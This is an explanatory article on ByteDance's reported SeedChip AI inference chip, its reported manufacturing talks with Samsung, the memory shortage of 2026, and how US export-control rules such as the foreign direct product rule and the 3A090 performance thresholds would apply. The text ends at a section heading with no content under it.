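# Samsung, ByteDance's SeedChip and US export controls

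## ByteDance's chip project and the February 2026 reports

SeedChip is the codename of an artificial-intelligence chip that ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, is reportedly developing for its own use. In *ByteDance developing AI chip, in manufacturing talks with Samsung, sources say*, Mo, Potkin and Pan (2026) reported for the news agency Reuters on February 11 that ByteDance was negotiating with South Korea's Samsung Electronics to have the chip manufactured, and that the talks also covered a supply of memory chips. ByteDance called the information inaccurate, and Samsung declined to comment. Any such deal would also have to comply with US export law, which applies to many advanced chips that factories outside the United States make for Chinese customers.

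### The company and its Seed unit

ByteDance is based in Beijing. Its products include the short-video service Douyin, the news app Toutiao and TikTok. American Bazaar counts Toutiao among the leading news aggregators in China. ByteDance has held only a minority stake in TikTok's US business since a sale, according to Asianet Newsable. It also sells cloud computing to other companies through its Volcano Engine division. Its chatbot Doubao had become the most popular in China by mid-2024, according to Fortune (2024).

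ByteDance founded Seed in 2023 to develop AI models and promote their use. In August, it released SeedRealtime, a model that can watch, listen and talk at the same time (Hsiao, 2026, *ByteDance's new "watch and listen" AI signals a broader Chinese push*). Seed's managers told journalists that they would expand their own pre-training rather than rely on distillation, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one, according to a December report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai (吕, 2026, *字节跳动回应国产芯片采用进度*). This approach is expensive because pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model, takes a great deal of computing. Seed has already completed pre-training on Chinese-made chips for one family of models, Seed-OSS.

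ByteDance's cloud division, Volcano Engine, seems to be developing SeedChip, although the codename suggests the Seed unit. Shi Yunfeng, the head of ByteDance's AI chip team, reported to the head of Volcano Engine, according to TechNode's *ByteDance’s AI chip chief has submitted his resignation, report says* (2026), which summarizes an article by the Chinese outlet LatePost. If so, Seed would be a user of the chip, perhaps the main one.

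SeedChip is for inference. Training sets the billions of numbers that make up a model. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests, which City AM's *Tiktok parent Bytedance joins race to build in-house AI chips* describes as the stage where language models generate responses. A company pays for a training run once, but it pays for inference every time someone asks Doubao a question or has Seedance, ByteDance's video model, make a clip. Because these products are so popular, even a modest saving per request could justify a chip used only for inference.

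### Who makes an AI chip

Four kinds of company usually share the work, and export rules treat them differently.

The chip designer decides what the circuits do and draws them. ByteDance would be the designer of SeedChip. A designer can hire another firm, such as the American company Broadcom, to do part of the drawing. The designer's work ends with tape-out, which Chen (2026), in *ByteDance targets early next year for next-generation CPU*, defines as the last stage of design before physical fabrication begins.

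A foundry then manufactures the design by printing many copies of the circuit, called dies, on a round slice of silicon called a wafer. The largest foundry is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), and Samsung runs a smaller one. A packaging company, or OSAT (outsourced semiconductor assembly and test), cuts the wafer into dies, mounts them in a package with electrical connections to the outside, and tests the result. The memory supplier makes the chips that hold the model and the data while the processor works on them. Many AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies that sit beside the processor inside the same package and feed it data quickly. These chips can't be packaged until the memory arrives.

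In August, for example, TSMC reportedly had a billion dollars' worth of completed dies for Apple's A20 Pro processor that it could not finish packaging because ordinary memory (DRAM) was short, which left Apple without processors to put into phones. The journalist Tim Culpan broke the story, and 杨 (2026) retold it in *三星电子向客户提议5纳米替代方案*.

US regulators call the chip designer an "IC designer" and the foundry a "front-end fabricator". Their rule of November 2026 requires a license when a foundry or an OSAT exports certain advanced chips by a designer without approved or authorized status, as 이 (2026) explained in *젠슨황發 美반도체 수출 규제에 삼성·TSCM도 부담*. Samsung is unusual in having a foundry, a memory business and packaging lines in one company. Beijing Bulletin's *Samsung foundry rebound gathers pace on AI chip wins*, drawing on The Korea Herald, describes that combination as Samsung's main pitch to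 customers who want custom AI chips. ByteDance could in principle give Samsung a design and receive finished processors.

### What Reuters reported, and from whom

Four people stand behind the Reuters story, none of them named, and few of its claims come from more than one of them.

| Claim | Sourcing |
|---|---|
| ByteDance is developing an AI chip and negotiating with Samsung to manufacture it | Two people familiar with the matter |
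| ByteDance aims to have sample chips by the end of March 2026 | The same two people |
| It plans to produce at least 100,000 of the chips in 2026, for inference | One of those two, and another person |
| It wants to raise production gradually, to as many as 350,000 | One source |
| The negotiations include access to scarce memory chips | One source |
| It plans to spend more than 160 billion yuan (about $22 billion) on AI-related procurement in 2026 | One source |
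| An executive told staff in January that AI spending would benefit every division | A fourth source, briefed on the meeting |

The talks have the firmest support. The memory part of the deal, which made it "particularly attractive" in Mo and colleagues' account, and the larger production figure each come from a single person. It is unclear whether that figure, 350,000, is a yearly rate or a total, and whether it applies to 2027 or later.

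Fabrication at an advanced process takes around three months, and packaging and testing follow. Although the sources did not say so, a foundry must have had the finished design by about the turn of the year, well before the story appeared, for samples to arrive by the end of March. If that foundry was Samsung, the two companies had already gone as far as a trial run, and their negotiations were presumably about volume, price and memory. This remains a guess, because Reuters did not name the foundry that would deliver the samples.

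The 160 billion yuan covers all of ByteDance's planned AI procurement for the year. More than half of it, or over 80 billion yuan (about $11 billion), was to go on Nvidia chips, including the H200, and work on the in-house chip. Mo and colleagues don't give the split between the two. In June, Correio do Brasil's *ByteDance Entra no Mercado de Chips com CPU Própria* (2026) gave a similar total of $22.8 billion for ByteDance's spending on AI infrastructure, though this figure may well come from the same source.

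Either way, ByteDance was not planning to live on SeedChip alone. It meant to go on buying from Nvidia while it could, and it was buying Chinese chips too. TrendForce's *ByteDance Reportedly Eyes Next-Gen In-House CPU for 2H27 Mass Production* (2026) relays a later Reuters report that the Shanghai company Iluvatar CoreX would supply it with at least 50,000 inference chips in 2026. Set beside that order, 100,000 SeedChips is a substantial number but not an outlandish one. (The comparison is only of units. Nobody has published how fast SeedChip is, so there is no way to compare the computing power.)

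The January meeting gives some idea of the motive. The executive was Zhao Qi, who oversees Doubao and its overseas version, Dola. Zhao conceded that ByteDance's models lagged behind those of leaders such as OpenAI and promised continued support for AI development in 2026.

### "Inaccurate"

A ByteDance spokesperson said that the information about the company's in-house chip project was "inaccurate" and did not elaborate. That statement would be true if ByteDance had no chip project, but also if it had a chip, was talking to Samsung about it, and planned to make, say, 80,000 in the first year instead of 100,000.

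ByteDance has confirmed none of the figures and has denied the story as a whole, whereas Samsung declined to comment. But the denial leaves open whether the two companies were in talks. Its reference to information about ByteDance's "in-house chip project" could be read as an admission that the project exists, but Mo and colleagues may have been paraphrasing, so I would not rely much on that wording.

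Some retellings overstated ByteDance's reply. The Decoder's *ByteDance turns to Samsung for custom AI chip production* says the company denied "the chip project", which goes further than the original reply. ByteDance also rarely comments on its chip work. Chen observed in June that it had expanded its chip design quickly and had never publicly disclosed any progress. Its curt denial is therefore weak evidence either way. Later reporting on its chip team is better evidence, and it makes the broadest reading of the denial, that there was never any chip, hard to believe.

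### How "memory chips" became HBM

The Reuters story refers to "memory chip supplies" without specifying the type. A short item on TechNode, an English-language site about Chinese technology, kept that wording, but Particle.news' *ByteDance in Samsung Talks for 'SeedChip' AI Processor as Company Disputes Report* describes the talks as covering access to high-bandwidth memory. TechRound was more careful but left much the same impression by following the claim about memory immediately with a sentence on demand for HBM3 and HBM4, two generations of high-bandwidth memory.

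HBM is a sensible guess, since Samsung is one of only three companies that make it at scale and most of the powerful AI processors on the market use it. But the sentence in Reuters would also fit if ByteDance wanted only server DRAM from Samsung. Every server needs ordinary DRAM, which was scarce enough in 2026 to delay Apple's phone processors. Some inference chips also do without HBM. The American designer Groq, for example, built its processors around memory on the die itself.

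Whether the deal includes HBM matters legally because the US control list has a separate entry for HBM, 3A090.c. Shipping HBM to a Chinese customer therefore raises questions that shipping ordinary server memory does not. The retellings present the type of memory as settled, but it is one of the open questions about this deal.

Some outlets changed other details. Techstrong.it wrote of "advanced negotiations" and of 350,000 units "annually", and Asianet Newsable described ByteDance as already "partnering" with Samsung. The original report gives neither the stage of the talks nor a yearly rate.

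### Before Samsung

ByteDance had been working on its own chip for years by then. Mo and colleagues date the effort to "at least 2022", when the company began hiring chip staff in earnest. LatePost, as cited by TechNode, reported that the AI chip team started in 2019 and planned a custom accelerator modeled on the Tensor Processing Units that Google designs for its own data centers. Both dates can be right if a small team came first and the hiring drive later.

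The first detailed reports came in June 2024 and concerned different partners. According to Fortune, which carried Bloomberg's reporting, ByteDance and Broadcom had discussed a custom 5-nanometer AI processor that TSMC would manufacture. (Nanometer figures label manufacturing generations; a smaller number means a newer process that packs more circuits into the same area.) The two companies had not reached a deal, but Broadcom already supplied an older 7-nanometer AI processor for ByteDance's data centers. Reuters reported at the time that the new chip would comply with US trade restrictions on China. ByteDance and Broadcom meant to get a steady supply of chips by staying within the limits that applied in 2024.

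It is unclear what became of that design, and it is safer to treat the Broadcom chip and SeedChip as two projects unless further reporting connects them. Mo and colleagues mention the Broadcom project only as background, without linking it to SeedChip, and moving a design from one foundry to another means redoing much of the physical layout. Shaik (2026), in *Samsung may make AI chips for the firm behind TikTok*, treats them as the same chip, which ByteDance was developing with Broadcom and planned to have TSMC make before it turned to Samsung. That may be right, since the project would suit Broadcom, which has long helped Google with its Tensor Processing Units.

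Two Chinese rivals were further along. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, unveiled Zhenwu, a chip for large-scale AI work, in January 2026, a month before the Samsung story. Baidu, which runs China's best-known search engine, was already selling its chips to outside customers and planned to list its chip unit, Kunlunxin, on the stock market. ByteDance had not yet launched a chip. By June it was considering buying AI chips from Baidu, a direct competitor, according to a report relayed by TrendForce, which suggests that its own chip was not about to arrive in quantity.

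### Since February

No public report appears to confirm whether the samples arrived by the end of March, which manufacturing process ByteDance chose, or whether it signed a contract with Samsung.

The closest thing to news of the chip came in November 2026, when LatePost reported, according to TechNode, that ByteDance's AI chip had reached tape-out that year but performed below expectations, and that the team was developing a successor. It also reported that Shi Yunfeng had submitted his resignation. TechNode's summary doesn't mention the codename SeedChip or name a foundry. If this is the same chip, ByteDance could have received samples by about the end of March, in line with the February timetable, only if tape-out came in the first days of January and production was rushed. The target may also have slipped.

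The disappointing performance reported after tape-out suggests that engineers had tested real chips rather than relying on simulations alone. If so, a foundry delivered samples at some point in the year. The poor performance also makes the 100,000 units planned for 2026 look doubtful. A company can still deploy a chip that is slower than it hoped, especially when it cannot buy enough of the alternatives, but it has less reason to order that many with a better version on the way.

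The story is also hard to follow because ByteDance has several chip projects and the press does not always distinguish between them. ByteDance has used an early version of its own central processing unit, a server's general-purpose processor, since late 2025, and Chen reported in June that a new version should go into mass production in the second half of 2027. Shi was also responsible for data processing units, which manage data traffic between servers. The Information described another inference chip, similar in structure to Groq's, for which ByteDance was working with the Chinese startup InnoStar Semiconductor on the memory. This could be the successor that LatePost mentioned, or a separate chip. ByteDance was also discussing custom designs with Qualcomm, but nothing had been signed when Constantin (2026) wrote *Qualcomm in talks to design custom chips for ByteDance*. By October, it was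 close to an agreement to buy data-center chips from MediaTek of Taiwan, according to TechNode's *ByteDance nears deal to buy MediaTek’s custom AI chips for data centers* (2026).

The evidence that Samsung took on ByteDance as a customer is indirect. A June rundown of Samsung's foundry business in Beijing Bulletin covered companies from Nvidia and Tesla to the Chinese electric-car maker Nio but did not mention ByteDance, though a confidential order would be unlikely to appear in such a list. In November, the Financial Times named ByteDance and Baidu's chip unit as Chinese customers of Samsung in a story about shipments that Samsung had halted under the new US rule. *美 수출통제 강화에 삼성·TSMC, 중국행 첨단 칩 일부 출하 중단* (박, 2026) gives the same account in Korean and adds that the halt did not cover every chip for these companies. Describing ByteDance as a customer, rather than as in talks with Samsung, suggests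 that some business had followed from the negotiations or had existed alongside them. It is unclear from the Korean account which chips Samsung was making for ByteDance, or whether SeedChip was one of them.

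## What Samsung would make and supply, and what it stands to gain or lose

Samsung could do all the work on SeedChip after the design stage in its own factories, and supply the memory as well.

The work starts with the logic die, the piece of silicon that does the computing. Samsung's machines use light to print a circuit pattern onto a wafer, etch it, add material and repeat these steps for dozens of layers, which is why fabrication takes so long. Probes then test each die on the wafer. The yield is the share of dies that work. A wafer costs about the same to process whether it produces forty good dies or eighty, so the cost of each chip depends largely on the yield.

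Only the working dies go on to packaging. If the chip uses HBM, each die is mounted with its memory stacks on an interposer, a thin layer of very fine wiring. One faulty stack can ruin a package with a working processor, so engineers test the parts before assembly and the whole package afterwards. Samsung would then ship the processors to ByteDance or to whichever company builds its servers.

TSMC also fabricates and packages chips, but it doesn't make memory, so its customers' HBM has to come from Samsung, SK Hynix or Micron. Samsung is on the US government's list of approved packaging companies. ByteDance may not have wanted that service, though, since the Reuters story doesn't mention packaging.

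Samsung's memory and foundry businesses also compete for manufacturing capacity. Each stack of HBM4, the newest generation, sits on a logic chip called a base die, and Samsung makes its base dies on its own 4-nanometer process, according to Beijing Bulletin. If SeedChip used the same process, every wafer for ByteDance would use capacity that Samsung could have used for its own HBM.

### Which process

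SeedChip's manufacturing process is still unpublished, but Samsung could plausibly use anything from its 8-nanometer class to its 2-nanometer class. All of these are below the 16/14-nanometer threshold in the US foundry rules, so the choice matters more for cost and speed than for whether those rules apply.

Samsung's older processes attract less attention, but they have good customers. The company makes autonomous-driving chips for Nio at 5 nanometers and does some of its work for Nvidia at 8 nanometers.

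Samsung's 4-nanometer yields are stable, according to TrendForce's *Samsung Foundry Reportedly in Talks With Chinese Carmakers Like BYD* (2026), citing the Seoul Economic Daily. The 4-nanometer line at Pyeongtaek, south of Seoul, has run at full capacity since late 2025, making chips for Qualcomm and others as well as the HBM base dies, according to the Korean business outlet Edaily, citing Reuters. By August, customers had booked all of Samsung's 4-nanometer capacity through 2027, and Samsung was offering them 5 nanometers instead, according to Shaik's *Samsung Foundry's 4nm production fully booked through next year* (2026).

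Samsung's 3-nanometer-class processes hurt its reputation the most. TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #Samsung* reports an older rumor that about 20 percent of the dies made on the second-generation version were usable.

Samsung began mass production at 2 nanometers in 2025. Its first product on that process, the Exynos 2600 phone processor, reached the market in the first quarter of 2026, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). Beijing Bulletin reported a yield above 60 percent for the first quarter, while Tom's Hardware's *Samsung's fab roadmaps examined* put it near 55 percent in August. Neither specifies which chip its figure describes, which may explain the difference. Both figures are below the roughly 70 percent that the industry often considers necessary for profitable mass production.

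A yield measured on a phone processor would also overstate the likely yield for an AI chip, because AI chips are usually much larger and one defect can ruin a whole die. If defects fall at random and 60 percent of 100-square-millimeter dies work, only about 5 percent (0.6⁶) of dies six times as large would work, because all six 100-square-millimeter parts must be free of defects. Designers do better than this in practice by adding spare circuits and switching off faulty ones. Even so, a large first chip on a process with so many defects would be risky.

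If SeedChip is a large die, 4 or 5 nanometers looks more likely than 2. The chip that ByteDance discussed with Broadcom in 2024 was a 5-nanometer design, which supports this if the two projects are related. Samsung's 4-nanometer line was already full when the talks became public in February, so 5 nanometers may have been easier to get. This is a guess from circumstantial evidence, and it would be weaker if the die were small.

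### A distant second

Samsung is the world's second-largest foundry, but TSMC is more than ten times its size. In the second quarter of 2026, TSMC took in nearly $40.2 billion, or 72.5 percent of the market, against Samsung's $3.26 billion and 5.9 percent, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). China's largest foundry, SMIC, was close behind Samsung at 5.4 percent. Counterpoint Research's *Global Semiconductor Foundry Market Share* measures the market differently and gives Samsung a slightly higher share, but shows that share falling from 10 percent in the second quarter of 2024 to 7 percent in early 2026.

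Samsung's foundry has lost money since 2022, according to industry estimates cited in *Why TSMC’s capacity crunch opens the door for Samsung’s foundry* (Moon, 2026). Outsiders have to estimate the losses because Samsung publishes no separate accounts for the foundry. Moon traces much of the trouble to factories that Samsung built before it had the orders to fill them. Depreciation, wages and maintenance cost the same whether a line is busy or idle.

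AI demand has since filled TSMC's best lines and sent some customers looking elsewhere. Samsung had already told customers in late 2025 that it would raise its 5- and 4-nanometer prices, according to EMSNow's *Strong AI Momentum to Drive 24.8% Growth in Foundry Revenue in 2026*. So it was not desperate for work on those processes when ByteDance came along, but it still had spare capacity elsewhere. Shaik estimated that Samsung was using around 70 to 80 percent of its foundry capacity in the summer of 2026, and Wang (2026), in *Samsung Foundry nears full utilization, but 2nm yields remain a hurdle*, expected its lines to be nearly full only in the second half of the year.

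### Why memory made the offer attractive

Memory was scarce in 2026 because AI servers use so much of it, and the shortage spread well beyond HBM. In January, the trade paper DigiTimes reported that Samsung would more than double its first-quarter prices for NAND flash, the memory used for storage (relayed in NewMaxx, 2026, *Samsung reportedly plans to more than double 1Q26 NAND flash prices*). The combined revenue of the five largest NAND brands then rose 77 percent from the first quarter to the second, according to TrendForce (cited in NewMaxx, 2026, *Combined Revenue of Top Five NAND Flash Brands Rises 77% QoQ*).

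By August, some of Nvidia's largest customers were facing price increases, in many cases of more than 15 percent, on servers with its AI chips. Ford and King (2026), in *Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%*, linked the increases to the cost of memory. New supply was slow to arrive. Samsung was aiming to increase its DRAM supply by up to 15 percent by the end of the year, according to Farooqui (2026), in *Samsung works to increase supply so that Apple doesn't buy Chinese memory*. Samsung's chief technology officer, Jaihyuk Song, had warned in February that the shortage would last through 2026 and 2027, as the investor site Parameter reported in *Samsung stock jumps on Nvidia HBM4 partnership news*.

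According to an August report relayed by NewMaxx (2026) in *Samsung Locks 70% of Memory Capacity Into 2031 Deals*, Samsung had committed 70 percent of its memory capacity to deals running to 2031, and HBM under long-term contracts cost about a fifth of the spot price. Buyers without a contract pay the spot price for immediate delivery. They had to compete for the remaining 30 percent, at prices that could make a cheap inference chip uneconomical.

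These figures date from six months after the talks with ByteDance became public, but the shortage was already severe in February. SamMobile's *Would you like some (semiconductor) wafers with that?* (2026) suggested at the time that ByteDance might be giving Samsung the chip order to get the memory. That seems plausible, because Samsung had no trouble selling memory but its foundry needed customers. By bringing foundry work, ByteDance gave Samsung a reason to find memory for it ahead of other buyers.

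Shaik had similarly argued a few days earlier that Samsung's eagerness for foundry customers gave ByteDance a chance to bargain over memory. The argument holds even if the memory was ordinary DRAM for servers. If it was HBM, US limits on HBM for China could have made the arrangement much less attractive.

### How large the order would be

Nobody has published SeedChip's die size, so any estimate of the wafers it would need is illustrative. Take a die of 600 square millimeters, which is large but not unusual for a data-center AI chip, and a yield of 60 percent, a reasonable assumption for a die of that size on a settled process. Wafers are 300 millimeters across. A common approximation for the number of whole dies that fit on one is

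π × 150² / S − π × 300 / √(2S)

where S is the area of the die in square millimeters. The first term divides the area of the wafer by the area of a die, and the second subtracts the dies that the round edge cuts off. For 600 square millimeters, this gives 117.8 − 27.2, or 90 whole dies, of which 54 would work. ByteDance would need about 1,850 wafers for 100,000 chips and about 6,480 for 350,000.

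The table repeats the calculation for a smaller and a larger die. The assumed defect density is the same for each, so the yield falls as the die grows.

| Die size (assumed) | Yield (assumed) | Good dies per wafer | Wafers for 100,000 chips | Wafers for 350,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 mm² | 70% | 100 | 1,000 | 3,500 |
| 600 mm² | 60% | 54 | 1,850 | 6,480 |
| 800 mm² | 50% | 32 | 3,130 | 10,940 |

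These are all small numbers for a large foundry. Samsung wants its new plant in Taylor, Texas, to start about 50,000 wafers a month. At that rate, starting the wafers for 350,000 chips would take four days in the middle case. *Foundry 2.0* (Zeng, 2026) puts TSMC's target for its 3-nanometer lines alone at 165,000 wafers a month.

The revenue would be modest too. Samsung reportedly cut its price for a 2-nanometer wafer to $20,000, about a third below TSMC's, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung raises advanced foundry prices by up to 15%*. An older process should cost less, so $20,000 is probably high for SeedChip. At that price, the 1,850 wafers would bring in $37 million and the 6,480 wafers about $130 million. The larger figure is 4 percent of what Samsung's foundry earned in the second quarter of 2026.

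This leaves out packaging, any design help and the memory. At $20,000 for a wafer with 54 good dies, each logic die would bring Samsung about $370. If SeedChip uses several stacks of HBM, the memory would probably cost more than that.

ByteDance's order was small enough that Samsung might fit it in even on a busy line, since 1,850 wafers spread over the last nine months of 2026 come to about 200 a month. But Samsung could also turn ByteDance away without losing much revenue. It stood to gain more from orders that might follow, such as for a second generation of the chip or from other Chinese internet companies that had seen the first one work.

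### Chinese customers

Chinese designers have few options for manufacturing advanced chips. SMIC has a 7-nanometer-class process, but Huawei and other strategic customers take up most of that capacity, and much of the rest of SMIC's production is at 14 nanometers or older, according to TrendForce's June article. The article gives this as one reason BYD and other Chinese carmakers were talking to Samsung about 4- and 2-nanometer chips.

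Chinese customers' lack of alternatives shows in the prices they accept. Samsung raised its prices on new orders in July 2026. Quotes for 4-nanometer work rose 10 to 15 percent for customers in China and the United States but only 5 to 10 percent for those in Taiwan, according to Tom's Hardware, which cited Reuters. Chinese customers accepted the increases and wanted more chips than Samsung could make. Samsung had to serve US customers and keep part of its capacity for its own chips, Reuters' sources said in *Samsung hikes chipmaking prices by up to 15% on demand spike*, published by Tuoi Tre News.

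Baidu is the closest precedent for a ByteDance order. Samsung supplied Baidu's Kunlun chip business with more than three years' worth of logic dies for AI accelerators, according to a 2025 Financial Times report cited by Tom's Hardware. A customer rarely buys dies so far ahead unless it fears losing its supplier. Samsung's chip exports to China grew 54 percent between 2023 and 2024, according to the same report. That figure may not be mostly foundry work, because Samsung also sells so much memory, but it gives some idea of how much business the company has to protect there.

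In June, industry observers cited in TrendForce's article still described ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu as potential Samsung foundry customers, with Baidu among the most likely because it had worked with Samsung before. This does not fit well with the idea that Samsung was already mass-producing SeedChip by then, although the Financial Times story that 박 relayed in November did count ByteDance as a customer.

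### American customers

Samsung's largest known foundry contract is with Tesla. It was signed in July 2025, runs through 2033 and is worth $16.5 billion. It covers the AI6 processor, which Samsung is to make at 2 nanometers in Taylor. The contract averages about $2 billion a year, roughly 16 times the $130 million estimated for 350,000 SeedChips.

Construction of the Taylor plant stalled through 2024 and into 2025, reportedly because Samsung had no committed customers for it and was struggling with yields. Samsung did not move equipment in until April 2026 and was aiming for trial production by the end of the year and full production in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware. Tesla's AI6 chip has slipped by around six months. Broadcom might also place 2-nanometer orders, but Liang (2026) writes in *Samsung's US 2nm ramp faces no room for error* that both those orders and deliveries of Tesla's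 AI5 chip depend on how well the plant performs.

The US government is also funding part of the project with an award of up to $4.745 billion. The Commerce Department runs that subsidy program and enforces the export rules on Chinese chips. Nothing suggests that it has linked the two, but Samsung would have good reason to avoid a dispute with the department over an order the size of ByteDance's.

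Less is known about Samsung's work for the AI companies themselves. In September 2026, Harrison Kim, the head of OpenAI's Korean office, said OpenAI was working with Samsung on "joint production and research" for its next-generation chips. Kim did not describe Samsung's role, and Samsung would not confirm anything about customers, according to TechSpot's *Samsung is working with OpenAI on next-generation chips* (2026). OpenAI is using TSMC to make its first chip, Jalapeno, which is for inference, like SeedChip. If OpenAI moves a later version to Samsung, that chip could compete with SeedChip for the same kind of capacity. Hsiao (2026), in *OpenAI's deeper Samsung tie-up lands on a foundry that is running out*, noted that Samsung was already short of capacity.

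Reports disagree on how far Samsung has progressed towards a deal to make chips for Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. Beijing Bulletin said in June that Samsung had joined Anthropic's latest funding round but that no foundry order had been confirmed. The Information's *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip* described negotiations, while Zafar (2026), in *Samsung Reportedly Lands Anthropic as Foundry Customer*, relayed a July report that Samsung had won the contract. Amazon and Google were reportedly also considering Samsung in early December, according to Lee (2026) in *TSMC’s 2nm Bottleneck Opens Door for Samsung, but Yield Is Key*.

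Chinese and American orders don't always compete for the same machines. Tesla's AI6 will run on 2-nanometer lines in Texas, so a ByteDance chip at 5 nanometers wouldn't use any of that capacity. It could even help Samsung by filling older lines that the new American customers don't want. There is more competition for capacity at 4 nanometers, where Samsung also has to make chips for Qualcomm, Nvidia's Groq chips and its own base dies.

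Samsung's bigger risk in taking ByteDance's order is legal. TSMC has faced a possible US penalty over chips it made for a Chinese designer, and a similar case against Samsung could cost far more than the $37 million to $130 million that the SeedChip wafers might bring in. Such a case would also come just as Samsung was trying to persuade American companies to trust it with their most important chips. ByteDance's order alone would hardly be worth a dispute with the US government, although Samsung has reason to keep its Chinese customers as a group, since they pay high prices and have few alternatives. Samsung would therefore want to be sure it could ship the chips legally before it made them.

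## How US law reaches a chip made in South Korea

Samsung could need permission from the US government to ship SeedChip to China, even if it makes the chip in South Korea and no American company handles it. The rules are in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces them.

The first question is whether US law covers the chip, or in the regulations' terms, whether it is "subject to the EAR". If it is, the second is whether the chip needs a license for this customer. The answers depend on how Samsung makes the chip, how powerful it is, and who is buying it.

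### US tools in a Korean factory

The foreign direct product rule applies US export law to goods made abroad when their makers used certain US technology, software or equipment. BIS has written several versions of the rule. The advanced computing version dates from October 2022, and BIS's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* sets out its conditions.

The product must be of a listed kind, such as the advanced AI chips in entry 3A090 of the US control list or computers that contain them. It must also be linked to US technology. Either it is the direct product of listed US technology or software, or it comes from a plant in which a "major component" is such a product.

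BIS's *Section 734.9 Foreign “Direct Product” Rules (FDPR)* (2024) defines a "major component" of a factory as any equipment that is essential to production, including testing equipment. One essential machine is enough, and a machine built in Japan or South Korea counts if it is the direct product of the listed US technology.

Samsung's plants have many such machines. The American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA make much of the equipment that chipmakers use to deposit material on wafers, etch it and inspect the result. In its rule on foundries, BIS (2025) stated flatly that making advanced chips requires US technology, software and tools. That is the regulator's view of its own reach, but Samsung would struggle to show that a 5-nanometer line was an exception.

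ByteDance's engineers probably also used American design software, since Synopsys and Cadence dominate that market. Even if they switched to Chinese software, the chip would still fall under US law because of the equipment in Samsung's factory.

The rule also depends on where the product is going. The November 2024 version applied only if the company knew that the product was bound for China or certain other countries, or for a Chinese-headquartered company anywhere. BIS widened this to the whole world in January 2025 and kept the wider scope in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). "Knowledge" in these regulations includes awareness that something is highly probable, so Samsung couldn't avoid the rule by not asking.

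### What counts as an export

Shipping SeedChip from South Korea to China would be a "reexport", the EAR's term for sending a covered item from one foreign country to another, even if no one had exported it before. An export, in the ordinary legal sense, leaves the United States, where SeedChip would never have been. If Samsung handed the chips to a ByteDance subsidiary inside South Korea, that would be an in-country transfer. The license requirements apply to exports, reexports and in-country transfers, and Samsung, as the company shipping the goods, would normally apply for the license.

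Processing a wafer is not a reexport, so Samsung could in principle make the chips and store them in a warehouse. But sending bare dies to a packaging company in Taiwan would be a reexport, even if the finished processors later returned to South Korea.

ByteDance might need a license even to send its chip design from Beijing to Samsung, before Samsung makes anything. The 2024 text of the rule also covers technology that a Chinese-headquartered company develops for producing a mask, wafer or die, if the technology is for a 3A090 chip and is the direct product of listed US technology or software. (A mask is the stencil that carries one layer of the circuit pattern.) The regulations require a license to send such technology out of China.

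In 2009 BIS issued an advisory opinion that providing computing power over a network was not subject to the EAR, and it reaffirmed that position in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). ByteDance could therefore rent time in someone else's data center on chips that nobody could have shipped to it without a license. The rule of November 2026 narrowed that option, but remote access never helped with SeedChip, because a company that orders its own chips wants them delivered.

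### The performance thresholds

Entry 3A090 sorts AI processors by two measures. The first is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = operations per second, in trillions × bit length of the operation

The regulations write this as 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, where MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate steps per second, in trillions. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Chipmakers by convention count that as two operations, so the figure on a data sheet can usually go straight into the shorter formula. If the chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

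The second measure is performance density:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area, in square millimeters

The applicable die area includes every logic die in the package that uses non-planar transistors, but not the memory stacks. Non-planar transistors rise above the surface of the silicon instead of lying flat in it, and they are used in every Samsung process that ByteDance might plausibly choose.

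A chip belongs in 3A090.a or 3A090.b if it meets both conditions in any row of this table.

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

BIS introduced these numbers in October 2023, when it replaced an earlier test, as the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) records. That test covered a chip only if it was both powerful and able to exchange data with other chips at high speed. Nvidia responded by selling China the A800 and H800, which had slower connections and nearly the same computing power. BIS concluded that such chips were almost as good for training AI models, and dropped connection speed from the test.

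The performance density threshold is meant to prevent another workaround. With a TPP threshold alone, a designer could split one large processor into several small ones, each below 4,800, and connect them in the server. Splitting the processor lowers the TPP of each piece but not its performance density.

Neither paragraph covers chips that are not designed or marketed for data centers, such as those in gaming PCs, if their TPP is below 4,800. This exception would hardly help ByteDance, which wants SeedChip for its data centers.

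### The H20 and the H200

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the 2023 rule. Its peak speed is 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, and its die measures about 814 square millimeters.

TPP = 296 × 8 = 2,368

Performance density = 2,368 ÷ 814 = 2.9

The H20's 16-bit speed is 148 trillion operations per second, half its 8-bit speed, so it gives the same TPP. That TPP is 32 below the 2,400 in the third row of the table, and the chip's density is a little below the 3.2 in the fourth. The H20 therefore falls outside both paragraphs, by margins too small to be accidental.

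The H200, which ByteDance was planning to buy, has a die of the same size but performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second.

TPP = 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

Performance density = 15,832 ÷ 814 = 19.4

That is more than three times the 3A090.a threshold on either measure. Nvidia's data sheet lists twice that speed, 3,958 trillion, but that figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut that skips some of the zeros in the data. The control list counts the speed without sparsity. The H200 is still a 3A090.a chip, although BIS (2026) introduced case-by-case review in January for license applications to export certain chips of this kind.

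A chip below the thresholds can still need a license. In April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it would need one to sell the H20 to China, because of the chip's fast memory and connections. The government later let sales resume under license. BIS can impose a requirement like this by writing to a single company, without changing the control list. Samsung could receive the same kind of letter about SeedChip.

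### Where SeedChip might fall

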